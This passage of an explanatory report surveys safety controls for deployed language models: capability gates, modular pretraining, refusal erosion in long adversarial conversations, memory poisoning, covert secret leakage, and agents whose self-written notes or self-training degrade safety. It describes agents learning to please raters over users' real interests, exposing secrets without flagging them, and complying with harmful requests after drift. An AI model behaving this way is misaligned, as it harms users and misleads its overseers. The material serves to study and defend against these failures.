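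Usefulness has no such guarantee. Suppose the model scores the right answer to every question above any wrong answer by a margin of 1, and each of two restrictions reduces that margin by 0.6. The model still gets everything right under either restriction alone, because the margin is 0.4, but it gets everything wrong under both, because the margin falls to −0.2. This means no formula can set a useful limit on the combined loss of accuracy using only the separate losses. In a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, no single profile changed accuracy on distant subjects such as philosophy and law by more than 1.6 points, but all three together reduced it by 17.1 points. An operator therefore has to test every combination that a real user might receive.

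Searching for profiles can also make a gate look better than it is. To guard against this, Vanagas and colleagues split the WMDP questions in half before they began, used one half for the search, and measured the results once on the other. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B in percentage points.

| Restricted subject | Accuracy lost, questions used in the search | Accuracy lost, held-out questions | Full model's lead over guessing, held-out questions | Accuracy lost in neighbouring subjects, held-out questions |
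|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 40.1 | 1.7 |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 22.8 | 2.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 | 16.6 | 0.6 |

Suppression fell by about half in biology and by two-thirds in chemistry. In cybersecurity, the restricted model did slightly better than the full one. All three profiles had also seemed to improve neighbouring subjects on the questions used in the search, but each did some damage on held-out questions. In SmolLM2, the chemistry restriction also improved performance in chemistry instead of reducing it.

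Even the successful gates were weak. The biology profile cut the model's accuracy above chance by less than a tenth, so an anonymous visitor would still get most of the full model's answers. A probe's accuracy fell about as much as the model's own, which suggests that the gate removed the suppressed knowledge rather than just hiding it.

The researchers limited how much each profile could damage the model's general fluency, and they found no cybersecurity profile within that limit. Part of the reason is that the full model answered only 43% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, which left fewer correct answers for a gate to remove. Among only the questions the full model answered correctly, cybersecurity was about as easy to suppress as biology.

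Both studies used small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights. Vanagas and colleagues state that gating does not withstand changes to the weights, so it works only while the operator controls them.

### Building the gates in during pretraining

The dials come after pretraining, when a model's knowledge of a subject is already spread through the network. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead use a form of gradient routing, called GRAM, from the start of pretraining. It adds small modules beside the main part of each layer, and the layer's output is

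$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main part, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 for a part that is switched on and 0 for one that is off. Text about viruses always trains the virology module, but trains the shared weights only some of the time. The operator can later switch modules on in any combination, so four modules give 16 versions of the model from one training run.

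The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights and gave it modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching modules off worked about as well as training separate models on filtered data, which took five times as much computing. The removed abilities were also about as hard to restore with a small amount of fine-tuning as they were in the filtered models, and much harder than after unlearning. A developer releasing open weights could delete the restricted modules first.

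GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. This had been one of the main hopes for gradient routing. With the modules off, the model predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, while a filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Even 60% is high, partly because general skill in English and programming helps with any subject.

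*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) controls access by switching off separately trained modules. It does not claim to remove knowledge, because although switching off a module proves that a request did not use it, the shared part of the model may be able to do the same work.

GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights, and with both methods the removed subjects became harder to recover as the models grew. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, and they do not know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

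## Limiting memory and keeping weights fixed after release

Modules and dials limit what a model can do for a single request. An operator can also limit what a system carries from one request to the next: the earlier messages in a conversation, the notes it keeps between conversations, and any changes to its weights. All of these can change the system's behaviour after its developer finishes testing it.

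### Behaviour in long conversations

Safety tests mostly use short prompts, but a deployed agent may have hundreds of pages in its context. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested whether length alone matters by giving four models harmless and harmful tasks that required several tools, and padding the context with up to 200,000 tokens of filler. In the main test the filler was random tokens, so it could not teach the models anything or persuade them.

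With more filler, some models refused more harmful tasks and others refused fewer. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% without filler and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or about 40% according to its results section. GPT-5's refusals stayed high throughout. Ability usually fell with more filler. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero, although that model accepts two million tokens. The drop in Grok 4 Fast's refusals is less alarming because it occurred at a length where the model could no longer complete even harmless tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 is slightly more worrying because, with up to 50,000 tokens of filler, it refused a little less and scored a little higher on harmful tasks.

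Filler did more damage after the task description than before it, perhaps because the model then had to act on instructions far back in the context. Repeating the instructions might therefore help. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drift No More?*, using simulated conversations with a shop or an airline in which the test models played the customer. They measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. Drift did not grow over roughly ten turns. Two reminders of the customer's goal lowered average drift by 6% to 12% and raised another model's rating of how well the customer kept to the goal by 16% to 27%.

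The researchers argue that drift levels off because something pulls it back. If $D_t$ is the drift at turn $t$, they fit

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

When $b$ is negative, high drift tends to fall, and drift settles at $-a/b$, where the right side of the equation is zero. In a harder test, a user spent eight turns asking for changes that conflicted with the original instructions. For Llama-3.1-8B, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, so the settling point was 20.4, and reminders lowered it to 17.6. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, reminders raised the settling point slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

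This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because random variation around a constant level would also give a $b$ close to −1, since a lower value would usually follow a high one. Four of the six fitted values lie between −0.95 and −1.25. The data therefore show no upward trend over eight turns, but they don't show that anything pulls drift back.

A much longer test with a hostile user gave worse results. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing one harmful request. The longest conversations had 101 turns, counting both sides' messages, so the tested model replied 51 times. A safety classifier labelled every reply, and the table gives the share it labelled safe.

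| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Specialist medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon construction | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Specialist medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapon construction | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Specialist medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapon construction | 100% | 52% | 36% |

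The decline began at about the second reply, so short conversations cannot fully explain why Dongre and colleagues found none. They also measured something different, closeness to another model's output, in conversations where nobody wanted harmful help. Since random filler did not consistently weaken refusals either, persistent pressure and the model's own earlier concessions probably matter more than length. Salmani and Lewis found some support for this. As the conversations went on, the user's messages became less openly harmful while the replies kept getting worse, though the classifier may have missed harmful aims in indirect wording. Their study covers only two requests and three fairly small open-weight models, and neither study tested reminders against a hostile user.

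### Turn limits and what replaced them

The bluntest remedy is to end the conversation, as Microsoft did with its Bing chatbot in February 2023 after users reported strange replies in long conversations. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft said that very long sessions, which Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reports as 15 or more questions, could confuse the model. The company expected little inconvenience, because most users found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Within days it raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, as Comeau (2023) reports in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*.

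A limit of five turns would have ended Salmani and Lewis's conversations just before the sixth reply, when between 39% and 62% of replies were already unsafe. To prevent most of the decline in safety, the limit would have to be two or three turns, and a determined user could still start a new conversation. Even a generous limit would stop an agent from fixing a program over hundreds of steps.

OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in August 2025, after cases of people using ChatGPT while in acute crisis. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point a user to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI suggested breaks during very long sessions but did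 not cap conversations. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it announced plans to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. It later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

By 2026 OpenAI was using memory as a safeguard. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, and the system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. For instance, a question about medicine doses may look harmless without the context of what the user wrote the day before.

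In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs came from separate conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. If the figures are broadly right, a full reset between conversations makes responses in such cases less safe, because it deletes the warning signs.

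### How a system remembers

A system with persistent memory can save text word for word or as summaries. When a new request arrives, the system searches its notes and retrieves the closest matches, often by comparing lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the request and of each note. Some systems retrieve only the most recent notes. Some agents keep plain text files that they read and edit.

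Each step can introduce errors. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that maintaining a memory can change who a piece of information seems to come from, what the system is allowed to use it for, and whether it is kept. For example, a summary might record a customer's guess as fact, or a password supplied for one job might turn up in another.

An operator can delete all of a system's notes at intervals, let them expire, or keep a separate store for each user or task. Keeping a separate store for each user still lets the system learn about each one, but keeps it from recalling one user's notes for another. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends controlling separately what a system writes, keeps, recalls and deletes. By default, the system should remember as little as possible, and people should be able to review and withdraw what it remembers.

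### Fixed weights and growing memory

Developers often treat a model with fixed weights as one whose behaviour is also fixed. This is true only in a narrow sense. Let $x$ be a request, and let $r(x,\ell)$ be the notes that the memory returns for it after $\ell$ past interactions. The model draws its answer $y$ from

$$y \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid x,\ r(x,\ell))$$

Fixed weights keep $\pi$ the same, but the answer to the same request can change as $\ell$ grows.

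Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, measured whether such changes make a system less safe when nobody attacks it. Counting unsafe answers over time would not have been enough. They ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from the energy company Enron in the period before its collapse, and unsafe answers accumulated with or without memory, partly because the emails themselves became more sensitive. The researchers therefore stopped at intervals, froze the memory and tested it with the same set of requests each time. Let $U$ be 1 if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to a recalled note. The rate of harm due to memory is then

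$$q(\ell) = \text{average of } U(x,\ell) \text{ over the test requests}$$

They applied this to eight kinds of memory in a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, each with about 4,000 interactions, and to the Enron emails. The rate usually rose as memory grew. It reached about 30% to 50% in the two simulated offices for systems that searched widely through old notes. It stayed roughly flat, often between 10% and 20%, for a memory limited to recent interactions.

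The researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot, so those figures do not estimate how often ordinary users would get an unsafe answer. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. The measure counts answers that memory made unsafe but not those it made safer, so it cannot show the net effect on its own. That omission alone would not make the rate rise with $\ell$, though, and in a separate comparison, agents with memory also gave more unsafe answers overall than the same agent without it.

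These failures can occur even when no single note is faulty. An assistant in the medical practice might recall one diabetic patient's records when another diabetic patient asks about medication. In another example, the system had emails offering one employee £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It summarized them as a range, and when a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000. Systems that searched widely and summarized heavily tended to do worst. Shuffling the order of the interactions mostly left the upward trend in place, so the memory's contents mattered more than the order in which the system learned them.

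Agents that work on a user's own computer showed the same trend for a different reason. The researchers gave them 20 routine programming jobs whose stored instructions would expose a password or similar secret, and filled the rest of the memory with up to 20,000 tokens of notes that contained nothing to leak. The agents exposed secrets more often as the notes grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform, and never pointed out the problem. With GPT-5.4, the rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another, so testing a model alone would not reveal how it behaves in a given product.

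Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that inspects the recalled notes before the model answers. It caught 97% of the harmful cases in the medical practice and 98% in the university office. Its reported scores imply that roughly half of its warnings in the practice and three-fifths in the office were false alarms. That is tolerable if a warning only makes the system answer without its notes, but less so if someone has to check every warning.

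### Corrupted notes and leaked secrets

An attacker can use the same process deliberately. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes several attacks, including one that plants a note through an email an assistant reads and leaves it dormant until a later request recalls it. Another spreads prohibited content over several interactions, so that it becomes harmful only when the system combines the pieces. A filter that checks each message on arrival may miss these attacks, so the system also needs to check notes when it recalls them. Ranking text by how much the system should trust its source helps only if each note still records where it came from. Keeping a separate store for each user limits the damage, because a false note in one store cannot affect other users.

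Memory also puts secrets into the context, and a model can leak them without stating them. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, told eight leading models to keep a number secret and then gave them ordinary, unrelated tasks. No model revealed the number in 160 direct requests. But the number slightly changed what the models wrote, and a decoder trained on each model's outputs could often recover it. The decoder recovered two-digit numbers perfectly from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four-digit numbers 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the eight models resisted the decoder when the number had four or more digits.

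The researchers suggest that a model gives away a secret value by avoiding it. Stricter instructions can make the leak worse. When Claude Opus 4.6 had a one-line instruction to keep the number secret, the decoder did no better than chance, but when the model had a long confidentiality policy, the decoder identified 64% of the digits. Ordinary memories can leak too. A trained classifier inferred facts such as a health condition from routine answers much better than a judge that only looked for the facts in the text, though it still made many errors.

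More capable models generally leaked more, so better models may not solve this. A model cannot leak a secret that is not in its context, so an operator can avoid the problem by loading a secret only for tasks that need it.

### Agents that learn the wrong lesson

Some agents keep notes on what worked to do better next time. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarize its strategies. They then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The notes also raised the share of requests for which it produced a working harmful program from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the notes, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests.

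The strategies came from legitimate work, and the weights had not changed. The extra text alone may explain some of the fall, since Hadeliya and colleagues found that even meaningless filler can change refusal rates. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below the original.

An agent can also learn to please people instead of helping them. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the ratings each case had received. In one medical case, the records favoured reassurance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Models including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet put past ratings above someone's real interests in more than 60% of cases, but none did so without the records. The researchers wrote the 40 cases to contain misleading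 patterns, so the figure measures how easily such records mislead a model rather than how often real ones would.

In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and inferred that refunds earn good ratings. This is a single simulation with ten test questions at each checkpoint, but it suggests that an operator can test an agent and find nothing wrong, yet the agent can become much less safe within the next ten conversations.

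Deleting the notes may not be enough, because agents can also save tools and procedures. Shao and colleagues had eight models write small programs as tools for one task and reuse them in a similar but riskier one. On average, 65.5% of the cases ended unsafely, either because the saved tool had a security flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In another test, an automatic search improved the steps a group of agents followed to write code. The winning procedure generated three answers and combined them, which looked harmless, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favored the most detailed answer. A reset meant to restore the tested system therefore has to restore its tools and procedures too.

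### What an agent loses without memory

The bank-customer tasks that Tablan and colleagues used also show how much a reset lowers an agent's success rate. They ran the tasks with Mistral Large, an open-weight model, and with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, correcting each agent after its failures. In a second experiment, each model could read the other's finished rules but could not add to them. The table gives the average success rate over four attempts at each of the 97 tasks.

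| Model | No memory | Writing its own rules | Reading the other model's finished rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% | 31.4% |

The middle column includes first attempts, when the agent had no rule for the task yet. On the fourth attempt, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 48 of the 97 tasks, up from 26 on the first. An operator who deleted the memory after every conversation would lose almost all of this gain.

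Resetting an agent's memory reduces performance much less when tasks do not recur. The agents attempted every task once before repeating any, so by the later tasks, the memory already held rules from most of the earlier ones. Those rules helped little on first attempts. Mistral Large solved nine tasks with memory and six without, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 with memory and 22 without. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The researchers think the rules helped little because each task depends on its own rule. A reset would reduce performance more in a job where lessons carry over from one task to the next.

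The last column of the table suggests a compromise in which a company could let an agent learn during a trial period, have people review its rules, and then make the memory read-only. The memory would stop growing, so the company could test it once, as it tests a model with fixed weights. Claude Sonnet 5 gained less than half as much from reading Mistral's rules as from writing its own. Mistral Large did better with Claude's rules than with its own, because Claude, the stronger model, had solved many more tasks. The rules also covered the same tasks as the test, so a frozen memory would help less as a company's products and policies changed.

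Because rules carry over so well, they are also a risk. A shared memory can give a weak model the lessons of a strong one, so an operator who stops one agent from learning also has to control what that agent reads from others.

### Rules for systems that learn after release

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft faced this problem before chatbots had memories. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished locked algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input and do not change with use, from adaptive algorithms, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process. The algorithms the FDA had authorized by then were typically locked.

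Requiring a new application for every change would discourage manufacturers from improving their devices, so the FDA now lets them submit a plan for future changes when they apply. Under guidance it finalized in December 2024, the plan has to describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

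The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or education. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs. Article 43 requires a new assessment of whether a system complies with the Act after any substantial modification. Changes that the developer specified in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

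These rules do not bind developers yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates that regulation to 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

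European aviation guidance is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that developers freeze before approval, and excludes systems that keep learning in service.

A chatbot with fixed weights and a growing memory fits poorly into these categories. Under the FDA's 2019 definition, it is arguably locked if the input includes the recalled notes, but adaptive if the input is only what the patient types. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' results support the second reading, since the same request can get a safe answer one month and an unsafe one later. Article 15 is easier to apply because it refers to systems that learn and does not mention weights. An agent that writes notes and later acts on them has the kind of feedback loop it describes. Planning changes in advance is harder, because a manufacturer can specify that it will retrain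 a scanner's software on images from new hospitals, but not what thousands of users will tell a chatbot.

### Models that retrain themselves

Weight updates a system makes on its own are even harder to plan for. Shao and colleagues tested several models before and after they trained themselves, including ones that had invented programming problems and learned by solving them. Safety declined in every model that had trained on data it generated itself. In two models with 7 billion weights, it declined gradually over 200 training steps, unlike the sudden change in the customer-service agent. The training data contained nothing openly harmful, so the decline fits earlier evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training.

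A model that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before it trained itself on tasks it had failed. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. Shao and colleagues tried a short round of safety training on only one model, and it repaired little of the damage, raising the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

These models were mostly small, and their safety training may have been easier to disturb than that of a leading commercial model. But Fan and colleagues' self-editing model improved at mathematics, which gives operators a reason to use such methods. The agent would improve without anyone collecting examples for it, but the operator would have to repeat the safety tests after every update. Tablan and colleagues list this retesting among the reasons companies seldom update a deployed agent's weights, along with the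 cost of training and the risk that the model will forget what it learned earlier.

Some commercial products already come close to continual updating. In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor said it was using data on whether users accepted its model's suggested edits to retrain that model, and releasing new versions throughout the day. Because the company runs the training itself and gives users the same model, it can test each version before release and return to an earlier one if something goes wrong. If each user's copy retrained itself, the company would have no common version to test.
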